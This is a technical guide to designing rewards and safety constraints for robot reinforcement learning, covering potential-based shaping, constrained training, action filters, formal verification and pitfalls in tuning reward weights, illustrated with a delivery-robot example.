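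Over an episode of n steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + ... = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last cancels, and the first, Φ(s₀), doesn't depend on the robot's actions. If the designer also sets the potential to zero at every real ending, the shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. The same holds from any starting state, so the value of each action in state s falls by Φ(s) and the advantages don't change. In a task that never ends, the last term fades to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. At a timeout that the algorithm treats as a continuation, the potential should keep its ordinary value.

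The potential must be zero when an episode ends, a condition that is easy to miss. Suppose the designer gives the delivery robot 20 points on arrival instead of rewarding progress. This has the benefit of rewarding the robot only for a safe trip, so a contact halfway returns −52, but the robot gets no encouragement along the way. Using the distance covered as the potential restores a signal at every step. If the designer forgets to set the potential to zero at the end, then, ignoring discounting, a completed trip returns 36 instead of 16 and a contact halfway returns −42 instead of −52. The indifference point rises from 24% to 46%, although the designer meant only to speed up learning.

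Discounting can also penalise forward progress. With γ = 0.99, a full-speed step from the 10-metre mark earns 0.99 × 10.1 − 10 = −0.001, and every forward step beyond it earns a small negative amount. These amounts still cancel over the whole episode, but they guide learning poorly. Jeon and colleagues found that the discounted form could make learning unstable, so they set γ to 1 in the shaping term and kept 0.99 in the rest of the algorithm. This adds 0.01 × Φ(s′) to each step, which breaks the guarantee, but the addition is tiny for their potentials, which are each about one or two points.

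The humanoid was trained ten times with each of three versions of its reward. The first had only the eight terms in the table. The second added direct rewards for an upright body, a height of 0.60 metres and tidy joint angles, and the third added these quantities as potentials instead. The humanoid learned to run about equally well with all three within 1,000 updates, and the potentials sped up learning only marginally. Returns varied less from run to run with the potentials, with a variance of 0.95, against 1.9 for direct shaping and 2.0 for no shaping.

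Direct rewards and potentials differed most clearly when the weight of one shaping term at a time was varied from 0.1 to 10 times its tuned value. Performance changed much less with potentials. With direct rewards, a large weight made the robot run worse in order to collect the shaping reward. The reward for staying upright harmed performance most, since a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. The robot trained with direct rewards also held its body almost exactly at the target height, at 0.596 metres, while the one trained with potentials ran at 0.639 metres.

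This robustness is useful for hints but makes potentials unsuitable for penalising harms. If a designer wrote a penalty for passing close to people as a potential, the robot would lose points as it approached someone and regain them as it moved away. A fast pass at 20 centimetres would therefore reduce its total reward very little, however large the weight. Frightening people is itself an outcome to avoid, so it needs an ordinary penalty.

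### Building an order of importance into the potential

Designers can often agree on how to rank requirements before they can agree on numerical weights. Abouelazm and colleagues turn such a ranking into fixed weights by raising a number below 1 to a higher power at each step down the ranking. With a base of 0.5, successive levels would have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, use the order to build a potential instead. The designer writes each requirement as a condition and labels it as safety, target or comfort. A safety requirement scores 1 if the robot meets it and 0 if not, while the other scores can take any value from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each score by the scores of all requirements in more important classes. For a delivery robot with one requirement of each kind,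 the potential is

Φ = safety + safety × target + safety × target × comfort

Halfway along the aisle, with a comfort score of 0.8, the potential is 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. A contact reduces it to 0. Comfort adds little near the start and more as the robot approaches the target. The robot's reward is the change in potential at each step, plus 1 point for reaching the target.

*HPRS* (2025), a longer study of the method, tested it on eight simulated tasks. It compared the method with, among others, a weighted sum with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for safety, target and comfort, and the reward experts had written for each task. For five of the tasks, the table gives the share of test episodes that met both the safety and the target requirements, from ten training runs with 50 test episodes each.

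| Task | Hierarchical potential | Weighted sum | Experts' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker on an obstacle course | 85% | 3% | 29% |
| Race car on a track | 73% | 75% | 74% |
| Car following another car | 99% | 81% | 97% |
| Four-legged robot | 90% | 7% | 96% |
| Humanoid | 74% | 0% | 99% |

The method needs no weights and avoids the collapses of the weighted sum, but it isn't always better than an expert's reward. On the humanoid, it was clearly worse at completing the task. Across all eight tasks, 0% to 15% of its test episodes broke a safety requirement.

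Putting safety first in the formula also has less effect than it appears to. If the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, that policy depends only on the 1 point for reaching the target and on when episodes end. A contact and standing still both earn 0, so the delivery robot would have no reason to prefer standing still to a contact. The published proof assumes no discounting and doesn't treat episode endings separately. If the potential keeps its value on arrival, a perfect trip returns 3, a contact returns −1 and standing still returns 0. Setting off is then the better choice unless more than 75% of trips end in contact.

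The comfort requirements did change how the trained policies behaved, so the guarantee evidently doesn't describe those policies exactly. With the requirements, the race car kept its controls smooth 70% of the time instead of 32%, but it drove more slowly and met its minimum speed 48% of the time instead of 89%. Training may have stopped short of the best policy, and the discount factor of 0.99 listed for several tasks also departs from the proof's assumption. To enforce a limit on injuries, a designer needs either a penalty large enough to change the best policy or a strict priority for safety outside the reward.

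### Learning the task before the restrictions

A reward curriculum changes the reward during training. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, split the reward into a base part, which describes the task, and a part for the restrictions on how the robot should do it:

r = base + w × restrictions

In the first stage, the robot learns from the base part of the reward alone. The algorithm switches to the full reward once its training loss suggests that the policy has learned the task, meaning that the critic has assigned high values to the policy's actions for long enough. It stores both the base and full rewards for every step, so it can reuse the first stage's data in the second.

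Freitag and colleagues tested this on 15 simulated control tasks, using a penalty for large actions as the restriction and running each setting four times. With w = 1, policies trained on the full reward from the start often failed to learn the task because they earned most of their reward by keeping their actions small. The curriculum matched or improved the task reward in nearly every case. On three tasks where it helped, they also tested discarding the stored data or the trained network at the switch to the full reward. Discarding the data made little difference, but discarding the network hurt performance badly, so the benefit came mainly from starting the second stage with a policy that could already do the task.

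A second test used a simulated mobile robot that had to reach a goal among fixed and moving obstacles. Its base reward was 100 points for arriving plus a small reward for progress. The restrictions covered speed, smoothness and staying near a planned path. Over eight values of w from 0 to 1, robots trained with the curriculum completed the task more often than those trained on the full reward from the start. The version that kept a high success rate at every value of w switched after about 477,000 of the million training steps on average. A version built on a different algorithm switched at about 170,000 and did less well at high values of w. Switching later might be better, but the algorithms differed too.

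The result gives some indirect support for raising a contact penalty in stages. But Freitag and colleagues left out the collision penalty because in their trials it mainly hindered exploration and didn't improve the final policy. Neither a collision nor a timeout therefore earned the arrival reward, and treating them alike in this way would be unacceptable near people. They also say they scaled the restriction terms to between −1 and 1, instead of 0 and 1, to discourage immediate crashes. That seems backwards, since negative rewards give a robot more reason to end an episode.

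Two stages are also too few for a very large penalty. If the delivery robot still touches someone on one trip in ten after the first stage, adding C = 1.6 million at once would teach it to stand still. Freitag and colleagues note that some policies got worse after the switch, that the threshold for switching strongly affects the result, and that they did no experiments on real robots. They cite a three-stage curriculum that its developers found largely ineffective.

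### The smallest penalty that makes the safe policy best

The weight on an accident could also come from the task itself instead of from an accepted accident rate. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the mildest penalty that makes the best policy also the safest one. They define a safe policy as one that makes the probability of an unsafe ending as low as possible from every state. Their formula for the reward at an unsafe ending, without discounting, is

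R = min{r_min, (r_min − r_max) × D / κ}

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards per step. The diameter D is the longest expected time to any ending, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The controllability κ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. Each pair of policies has a largest difference in that chance across all states, and κ is the smallest of these largest differences over all pairs.

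Avoiding danger might mean getting the worst reward instead of the best at every step, for as long as an episode can last. That loss is at most (r_max − r_min) × D. If the safer policy reduces the chance of an accident by only κ, the penalty must be 1/κ times the loss to make up for it.

In their smallest example, the unsafe state is one step from the start, the goal is two steps away, and each step gives a reward of −1. If actions always work, reaching the goal returns −2, so the unsafe state needs a reward below −2. If the first action goes the wrong way a quarter of the time, κ falls to 0.5 and the formula gives −4 instead.

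The formula's value is better understood as a penalty that is large enough than as the smallest one that works. Nangue Tasse and colleagues present it as exact, so that any milder penalty makes the best policy unsafe, but their own example contradicts this. Comparing the two routes by hand in the second case gives a threshold of about −2.3, and their plots show that milder penalties than the formula's can be enough when actions are very unreliable.

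Because D and κ are hard to measure, their algorithm uses the critic's value estimates instead. It tracks the highest and lowest values the critic has predicted, and sets the reward for an unsafe ending to the lowest value minus the highest or to the lowest reward seen, whichever is lower. This treats κ as 1. The penalty can only grow during training, and it grows if accidents reduce the critic's lowest estimate.

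Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested fixed rewards from −5 to 0 for entering lava in a grid world where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. Harsh penalties slowed learning and mild ones led to unsafe policies, while the learned penalty gave a good balance and grew as they made the moves more random. They then trained a simulated robot to reach goals among hazards, ending the episode at any collision. They report that it learned to complete its tasks while avoiding hazards that robots trained with other methods often hit. Two of those methods treated safety as a separate limit on accumulated cost, which the researchers had set to zero.

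The formula has limits when applied to the delivery robot. Ordinary rewards run from −0.02 to 0.1 per step and an episode lasts at most 600 steps, so with κ = 1 the penalty is 0.12 × 600 = 72. If two policies differ in contact probability by only 1 in 1,000, κ is 0.001 and the penalty becomes 72,000. In a real aisle, many pairs of policies are almost equally safe, so the penalty grows without bound as κ approaches zero.

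The definition of safety is also a problem. If a timeout counts as a safe ending, standing still is the policy with the lowest chance of contact, and a penalty large enough to satisfy the formula would make standing still the best policy. The designer would still have to decide how much risk to accept for a delivery.

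## Decide which safety requirements to take out of the reward

A contact penalty sets a price, and the contact rate is whatever the trained robot produces at that price. A constraint works the other way round. The designer fixes the acceptable rate and the algorithm finds the price:

maximise the expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ d

The cost is a signal separate from the reward. For the delivery robot, it could be 1 if the robot touches a person and 0 otherwise. The expected cost per trip is then the contact rate, and d is the agreed limit on that rate, 1 in 100,000. A policy that exceeds this limit violates the constraint, however many deliveries it makes.

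Designers can also enforce a requirement in ways that don't use an average limit. The methods differ in what they guarantee and when:

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Holds during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned penalty | Expected cost within the limit | Training converges; the cost measures the harm | No |
| Ending the reward on a violation | No further reward after a serious violation | Future reward is positive; the simulator registers every violation | No, the robot learns from violations |
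| Strict priority | No avoidable violations, whatever the loss in performance | Training finds the best policy | No |
| Action filter | Every command meets the limit | Accurate model and sensors; a safe command exists | Yes |
| Independent stop | The robot brakes when its safety sensor detects someone | Working sensor and brakes; enough stopping distance | Yes, if fitted during training |

### A penalty that adjusts itself

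The usual way to solve the constrained problem is with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. The policy trains on the reward r − λc, where c is the cost, so λ does the same job as the contact penalty C. After each batch of trips, the algorithm updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

The step size η controls how fast λ moves. Suppose the limit early in training is one contact in 100 trips, λ starts at 50 and η is 500:

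| Batch | Contact rate | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | +45 | 95 |
| 2 | 5% | +20 | 115 |
| 3 | 2% | +5 | 120 |
| 4 | 0.5% | −2.5 | 117.5 |

With a hand-set penalty of 120 and a contact rate of 12.5%, setting off would still score as well as standing still. A learned penalty would instead rise by 57.5 after every batch with that contact rate, until the robot drove more carefully or stopped driving. λ falls in the fourth batch because a constraint doesn't reward the robot for being safer than the limit.

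The designer still has to think about the scale of the cost. Multiplying both the cost per contact and the limit by 100 leaves the requirement the same. But each update then changes λ by 100 times as much, and λ multiplies a cost that is 100 times larger, so the penalty per contact changes 10,000 times as fast. The first batch would raise that penalty by 450,000 points instead of 45, and the robot would probably learn to stand still.

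λ adjusts slowly when harms are rare. At the real limit of 1 in 100,000, a batch of 1,000 trips with no contact lowers λ by 0.005, and a batch with one contact raises it by 0.495. If the robot touches people three times as often as the limit allows, 97% of batches still contain no contact. On average λ rises by 0.01 per batch, so a rise of 100 takes 10 million trips. A larger η speeds this up but makes λ jump more after each contact.

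*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) adapts Lagrange multipliers to algorithms that use a critic. The critic learns from the penalised reward, which discounts future costs, but the algorithm updates the multiplier λ with the original, measured constraint. If the delivery robot's limit applied to discounted cost instead, with γ = 0.99, a contact halfway along the aisle would count as only 0.37, and the limit would allow 2.7 times as many such contacts as intended.

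Tessler and colleagues prove that their method converges to a policy within the limit. The proof requires the policy to learn faster than λ changes and to meet the limit whenever training settles at a local minimum of the discounted cost. Neither condition restricts what the robot does before the method converges.

The tests used six simulated robots and limited average motor torque to 25%. The final policies exceeded the limit on three of the six, with the worst at 26.7%. Fixed penalties did not transfer from one robot to another. A weight of 0.1 left the swimming robot at 32.8% torque, while the same weight stopped a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah from making any progress. With the learned penalty, HalfCheetah kept running, but its torque was 26.7%, slightly over the limit. The learned penalty did badly on a two-legged walker, which earned a reward of 592. With no penalty, the walker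 earned 3,364 and used 24.6% torque, already within the limit.

ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an attempt to reproduce the HalfCheetah result with a standard PPO library. The attempt reached a similar result but needed much larger values of λ, possibly because PPO limits how far each update can move the policy. It also needed a higher learning rate for λ than for the policy, which violates an assumption of the convergence proof.

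Researchers have since applied constrained training to real robots. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) limits the probability of a violation instead of its average size, and transfers the policy from simulation to Bolt, a small two-legged robot. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) trains a Unitree G1 humanoid with limits on jerky movement, but describes constrained learning on humanoid hardware as an open challenge. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adjusts penalty weights while a four-legged robot learns in the real world. It notes that no method yet guarantees near-zero violations during learning.

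### Ending the reward on a violation

A simpler method, Constraints as Terminations, needs no λ. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, use it to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. At each step, the algorithm calculates a probability of termination:

δ = the largest value, over all constraints, of p_max × min(violation / worst violation seen, 1)

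The method then multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ. For each constraint, the designer sets p_max, the largest value δ can take, to 1 if the constraint is hard and lower if it is soft. Suppose the delivery robot exceeds a speed limit near people by 0.1 metres per second, the worst excess so far is 0.5 and p_max is 0.5. Then δ = 0.5 × (0.1 / 0.5) = 0.1, and the robot loses 10% of its remaining reward. If it speeds by the same amount for ten steps, it keeps about 35% of the reward from the tenth step on.

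This deterrent weakens as the robot nears its destination, where someone is waiting for the parcel, because its strength depends on how much reward is left to earn. Without discounting, the robot still has 8 points to earn at the halfway mark, so it loses about 0.8 points for one step of speeding. Half a metre from the destination it has 0.4 points left to earn, so it loses 0.04 for the same violation.

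Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues say that soft constraints are strong preferences, not guarantees, because a policy will accept small violations that earn enough extra reward. Hard constraints can also leave room for such a trade, although they regard them as leaving none. Their formula gives a violation only a fifth as bad as the worst one seen a termination probability of 0.2, even at p_max = 1, so a hard constraint needs a yes-or-no measure of violation. A robot that loses only its future reward also keeps what it has already earned. A delivery robot that touches someone halfway still has about 8 points, against 0 for standing still, so termination alone would favour setting off at any contact rate.

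They also identify a problem with combining termination and ordinary penalties. If the reward at a step is negative, multiplying it by 1 − δ makes it less negative, so the penalty shrinks when the robot violates a constraint. They avoid this by writing every such term as a bounded positive reward, for example by rewarding low power use instead of penalising high power use.

In simulation, the constraints cut the time spent violating soft limits by up to a factor of ten compared with an unconstrained policy. The robot broke no hard constraint in these tests, but a limited number of simulated episodes can't rule out rare violations.

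### Putting safety strictly first

Strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, compares two policies on safety alone and considers deliveries only if the two are equally safe. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give the example of a self-driving car that never leaves the garage because any trip carries some risk of a collision. The delivery robot would stand still for the same reason, even if it would touch a person only once in a billion trips.

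They instead use a weaker ordering. They score each policy by its normalised task reward plus b^w times its compliance with each rule, where w is the rule's rank, then search for the penalties that produce the best score. With a very large b, the ordering approaches strict priority. In the video game Pac-Man, raising b slightly improved compliance with the top-ranking rule but made compliance with the rule below it much worse.

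The weaker ordering brings back the exchange rate that strict priority was meant to remove. If contact is the delivery robot's only rule and b^w = 10, setting off scores higher than staying put unless more than about one trip in ten ends in contact. Matching the agreed limit would take a b^w of about 100,000. A constraint avoids the garage problem more directly, because all contact rates below d are equally acceptable and the best policy within that limit is the one that delivers best.

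### Blocking unsafe commands

An action filter sits between the policy and the motors and replaces any command that would break a limit. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) presents one called ATACOM, which converts the policy's output into movements that stay within the limits. For example, if the robot had to stay on the surface of a sphere, ATACOM would allow only movements along that surface. The robot can then explore at random from the start of training without deliberately leaving the safe set. In simulated air hockey, robot arms learned good policies with low constraint violations throughout training. Some small violations remain because a digital controller acts in steps, and a higher control rate reduces them.

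The guarantee requires each limit to have a formula that depends only on things the robot controls, such as its joint positions and speeds. This excludes a pedestrian's position. Robohub compares the problem to prey that dodges predators at every step until a group surrounds it. A filter for the aisle therefore has to act before contact becomes unavoidable. Suppose the delivery robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes from 1 metre per second in one more second. It travels 0.7 metres before stopping, while a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.8 metres, so the filter has to start braking by the time they are 2.5 metres apart. If the scanner first detects the person at 2 metres, as they step out from behind a shelf, the robot will still be moving when they meet, even if the filter works perfectly.

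Some systems hand over to a separate recovery controller instead of correcting one command at a time. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, tested this on three simulated robots. The policy controls the robot while its height and tilt stay within a safe region, and a previously trained controller takes over outside it. They compared this with ordinary PPO and two constrained methods, PPO with a learned penalty and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which builds the limit into each policy update. The table gives the average number of falls over a whole training run, from ten runs each:

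| Robot | PPO | PPO with learned penalty | CPO | SafeExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 9 | 17 | 15 |
| Ant, with four legs | 37,600 | 3,586 | 838 | 866 |
| Unitree Go1, with four legs | 17,458 | 12,859 | 37,364 | 830 |

The constrained methods worked well on the easiest robot, but the Go1 fell more than twice as often when trained with CPO as with PPO, which has no constraint. With CPO, it ended with 0.96 falls per episode against a limit of 0.05, so setting a limit in the software is not evidence that the robot meets it.

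SafeExplorer's advantage is smaller than it appears in the table, because the recovery controller also fell while it was learning. If those falls count towards a single training run, the reduction in falls compared with PPO shrinks from 21-fold to 2.8-fold on the Go1 and from 43-fold to 2-fold on the Ant. The method also depends on a reliable recovery controller. On the Ant, 8.7% of interventions ended in a fall. Another simulated walker fell about three times as often with poor recovery controllers as with PPO alone. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing how often the controller prevents a fall before using it in training.

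A filter or recovery controller can also distort what the policy learns. If the policy commands full speed and the filter brakes, the braking causes the good outcome, but ordinary PPO reinforces the command for full speed. SafeExplorer leaves steps where the policy's action was overridden out of the main policy update, and has the policy imitate the recovery controller's actions only when the recovery succeeded.

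An independent safety-rated stop is a separate circuit, usually with its own sensor, that brakes the robot or cuts its power when someone enters a protected zone. It doesn't rely on the policy or the filter, so it still works if training went badly wrong. Certification has to establish the circuit's safety rating, but that rating doesn't cover whether stopping is safe. A wheeled robot is usually safe once it stops, but a legged robot that loses power may fall on the person who entered the zone.

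### Checking the policy after training

Designers can also leave a requirement in the reward and check mathematically whether the trained network meets it. Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, for a simulated surgical robot that lifts fat tissue to expose a kidney tumour. They use the term "safety constraints", but they trained the network with an ordinary fixed penalty of 1 whenever the instrument left its workspace or the arm touched an organ.

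The verification came afterwards. Under each requirement, the network must prefer some other action to the unsafe one for a certain range of inputs. The program calculates the lowest and highest score each action could get anywhere in that range. If the actions' scores overlap, it splits the range into smaller pieces and calculates again, aiming to prove each piece safe or unsafe. The violation rate is the unsafe share of the range.

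The penalty reduced the average violation rate over 11 requirements from 27.02% to 3.07%, and the robot exposed the tumour about equally well with or without it. But all the violations that remained were of two requirements. One of them, the limit on the side nearest the spinal column, had a violation rate of 24.4%, and injury there could be severe.

The violation rate is the share of possible inputs for which the network breaks a requirement. Pore and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on the probability of breaking the requirement, but a robot that spent most of its time on those inputs would break it far more often than the rate implies. Their robot rarely reached unsafe states in 1,000 simulated episodes, which is reassuring for that simulation. The proof also covers only the network, so it doesn't account for a wrong tumour position or a patient who moves.

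### Objections to constraints

A limit on average cost can allow rare, severe events. If the delivery robot's cost is contact force and the limit is 0.006 newtons per trip, one 600-newton blow in 100,000 trips and one 10-newton touch in about 1,700 trips both meet the limit. If the cost counts contacts instead, and a child runs into the aisle on one trip in 100,000, the robot still meets its limit even if it hits the child every time. Separate limits for severe impacts and for the people most at risk address both cases, but each new limit concerns a rarer event and needs more data. The unit also matters, because a limit of one violation per 1,000 control steps allows one violation every five trips when a trip takes 200 steps.

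A cost function can be as wrong as a reward function. If the bumper covers only the front of the robot, brushing past someone sideways adds no cost, and the policy may learn to do that. Penalising only some requirements can also make violations of the others worse. In the surgical study, one policy trained with penalties for only three of the requirements violated a different one over 100% of its range, compared with 29.8% for the policy trained with no safety penalties. Constraints are still easier to inspect than reward weights, although inspection helps only with the requirements that designers have listed. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that designers state constraints in physical units, and a safety officer can question "0.3 metres per second near people" more easily than a weight of −0.0001.

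Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, object that constrained methods need carefully tuned safety thresholds, because a bad threshold leads to a poor policy. Their method instead reduces the reward for actions that a second critic rates as risky. In seven simulated tasks, it had considerably fewer violations than six other methods, with similar or better returns. But the designer still has to set how aggressively it trades safety for performance. For harm to people, having to choose a threshold is an advantage of constraints, because the people affected can debate an accident rate before training starts. That advantage would be lost if the threshold were tuned afterwards to get better deliveries.

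### Sorting the delivery robot's requirements

A requirement belongs in the reward if the people affected would accept a little more of the harm in exchange for a better delivery. Energy use passes this test and contact with a person doesn't. The other requirements depend on what the robot controls:

| Requirement | Where to put it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low energy use, smooth steering | Reward | Small trade-offs hurt nobody |
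| At most 0.3 metres per second near people | Action filter | The robot controls its own speed at every step |
| At most one contact in 100,000 trips | Constraint | Contacts also depend on how people move |
| Braking when someone is too close | Independent stop | It has to work when the policy and the filter fail |

Engineers can make the filter's limits stricter in use than in training. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) describes a controller for legged robots with limits that can be adjusted at deployment. Loosening or removing the filter is more dangerous. The Go1 still needed its recovery controller on about 5% of steps at the end of training. A delivery robot whose filter has always braked for it may never have learned to slow down for people by itself.

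## Tune the reward without fooling yourself

Even with the strictest safety requirements outside the delivery robot's reward, the remaining terms need weights. Most designers find them by trial and error. They train a policy, watch what it does, adjust a weight and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function this way.

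Every round is another chance to mistake luck or a change of scale for a better robot. This procedure reduces the risk:

1. Before training, choose outcome metrics that don't depend on the weights, and decide which results would rule a version out.
2. Log every reward term both in its raw unit and after weighting.
3. Change one weight or setting at a time, and write down the expected effect first.
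4. Train each version several times with different random seeds.
5. Keep some scenarios and seeds unseen until the end, then test the chosen version on them once.

### Metrics that the weights can't change

For the delivery robot, four metrics cover most of what people care about:

| Metric | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Contacts per 1,000 trips | The harm that the safety goal limits |
| Peak contact force | The difference between a brushed sleeve and a serious blow |
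| Smallest distance to a person, and the speed at that moment | Near misses, which give some evidence on trips without contact |
| Share of parcels delivered, and trip time | A robot that is safe only because it stands still |

One metric is rarely enough. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes a project in which an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, ran more than 70 experiments on a simulated four-legged robot. People set the broad direction, while the agent edited the reward, launched training runs and read the logs. In one comparison, two learning methods produced robots that survived most episodes, but one did so by standing still. Its velocity error stayed above 1.4, compared with less than 0.3 for the robot that walked.

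### Why total reward misleads

Suppose the designer raises the delivery robot's progress weight from 1 to 1.5, with C = 50. The retrained robot touches people on 2% of trips instead of 1%. If contacts happen halfway along the aisle, the average trip looks like this:

| Term | Old version, raw | Old version, weighted | New version, raw | New version, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 19.9 m | +19.9 | 19.8 m | +29.7 |
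| Moving | 199 steps | −3.98 | 198 steps | −3.96 |
| Contact | 0.01 | −0.5 | 0.02 | −1.0 |
| Total | | 15.42 | | 24.74 |

The total rises by 60%, although the new robot delivers slightly less and touches twice as many people. Under the old weights, the new robot would score 14.84, less than the old version did. The designer can compare totals only by scoring every version with the same weights, whatever weights each was trained with.

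In the quadruped study, the agent raised the weights for following the commanded speed and turning rate by 40%, from 5.0 and 2.5 to 7.0 and 3.5. Total reward rose by 34%, from about 116 to about 155. But tracking quality, measured by dividing each tracking term by its weight, stayed at about 0.88. The velocity error, which doesn't depend on the weights, rose slightly, from about 0.29 to 0.32.

That last difference is weak evidence that higher weights harm tracking, because another run with the higher weights had an error of 0.27, and the study's best run, with an error of 0.263, also used them. In a cleaner later test, the agent started from the best run's settings and raised the tracking weights by another 14%, to 8.0 and 4.0. Total reward rose by 13%, from 153.4 to 174.1, but the velocity error worsened to 0.282, so anyone choosing by total reward would have picked the robot that tracked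 worse.

### What a single change can tell you

Changing one weight at a time shows the effect of each change, but that effect may depend on the other weights in use. Early in the quadruped study, the agent tried penalties of 10 for wrong body height and for tilting. Learning collapsed, and every episode ended with the robot's body hitting the ground. The best reward later in the study included penalties of the same size, but with stronger tracking terms and a milder contact-force penalty. A weight that failed early is therefore worth retesting once the rest of the reward has changed.

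The right reward also depends on the learning algorithm and its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and discount factor). Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit if it performs better than another in one learning setup but worse across a wider range of setups. They tested this on a small grid where a program has 200 steps to eat as often as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward assigns one number to each combination of hunger and thirst.

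They compared 5,196 such reward functions by how often the trained program was not hungry. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, the new ranking was largely uncorrelated with the old one. Some rewards that worked well in one setup did badly in another.

They then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for the same kind of task. Of the experts, 68% overfit the reward to their algorithm and settings, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy didn't do the task. The second figure is more worrying because a grid task is much simpler than a robot's.

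Booth and colleagues trace some of these errors to experts' tendency to rate how good each situation is compared with the others, whereas the algorithm adds the ratings up over time. For example, a small reward for every step spent well away from people can, like any bonus per step, give the robot more total reward for standing still than for delivering, even though it seems sensible as a rating.

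Even the right scale for the reward can depend on the algorithm. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) trained a small four-legged robot directly on hardware with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common alternative to PPO. The robot learned poorly with the original reward but consistently with one 100 times as large. SAC adds a bonus for acting randomly, and a larger reward makes that bonus count for less. Comparing two algorithms using a reward tuned for one of them therefore favours that algorithm.

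### Luck between training runs

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, including the network's initial weights and the actions it tries. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce robots that behave very differently. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) measured this in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks.

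On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed. On another, getting a two-legged walker to stand, PPO's returns ranged from about 200 to 900 out of a possible 1,000. With a 30% failure rate, a designer who trains three times has a 34% chance of seeing no failures, and needs nine runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The usual error bars can hide this. The standard error describes uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks with more runs even if the runs remain just as different from each other. The standard deviation doesn't shrink in this way, but on the pendulum task the range of one standard deviation around the mean missed the failed runs entirely. Tanaka and Mahmood instead propose reporting the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the possible range:

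spread = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (maximum − minimum)

On 21 tasks that four algorithms could all partly learn, the average spread was 29% for PPO and 20% for SAC. TD-MPC, which learns a model of the robot's surroundings, was the steadiest at 12%. With only five runs the percentiles are rough, so plotting every run is better.

This variation casts doubt on small gains in the quadruped study, where the velocity error fell from 0.271 to 0.266 and then 0.263. Khandelwal and Gupta report reproducing the best result five times on three graphics processors. But the repeat in their main results table matches the original reward and error to every printed digit, which suggests that it used the same seed. A repeat with the same seed would confirm that the software is repeatable, but not that the reward is better.

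For safety, the worst runs matter more than the average. A robot uses one trained network, so the designer has to test that network. A good average over other seeds doesn't make it safe. Retraining the robot with the same reward produces a new network, which needs its own tests.

### Keep the final test unseen

Choosing the best of many versions favours lucky ones. Suppose a designer tests 20 versions of the delivery robot on 1,000 simulated trips each, and every version touches someone on one trip in 1,000 on average. About seven versions will touch no one in the test. The designer may pick one of those and believe that tuning has removed the danger.

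Fresh trips with new seeds would correct that mistake. New scenarios test whether the weights suit only the pedestrians used for tuning. For the delivery robot, these scenarios might include a child running out from behind a shelf, a person in a wheelchair and someone stepping backwards while talking. If the designer adjusts the reward after seeing the results, these scenarios become part of tuning and the next final test needs new ones.

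### Letting a program do the tuning

Automated tuning adds a second search around the training. An outer program proposes a reward, the learning algorithm trains a policy on it, and a separate score measures how well that policy did. The outer program uses this score, rather than the reward, to choose which policy to keep.

#### Searching weights and hyperparameters together

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, tuned the two together because the best value of one often depends on the other. In a simulated moon landing, the best reward weight for distance to the landing pad depended strongly on the hyperparameters, while the best weight for tilt hardly changed.

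Their outer program tries many combinations with short training runs and gives the promising ones longer runs. It scores each by a plain task objective, such as distance walked or dirt wiped from a table, averaged over three seeds. They then retrained each winner with ten further seeds. With SAC, the typical scores were:

| Task | Default settings | Weights tuned | Hyperparameters tuned | Both tuned |
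|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Robot arm wiping a table | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

Each SAC search cost as much as 80 full training runs. On two easier tasks, tuning both generally did no better than tuning one.

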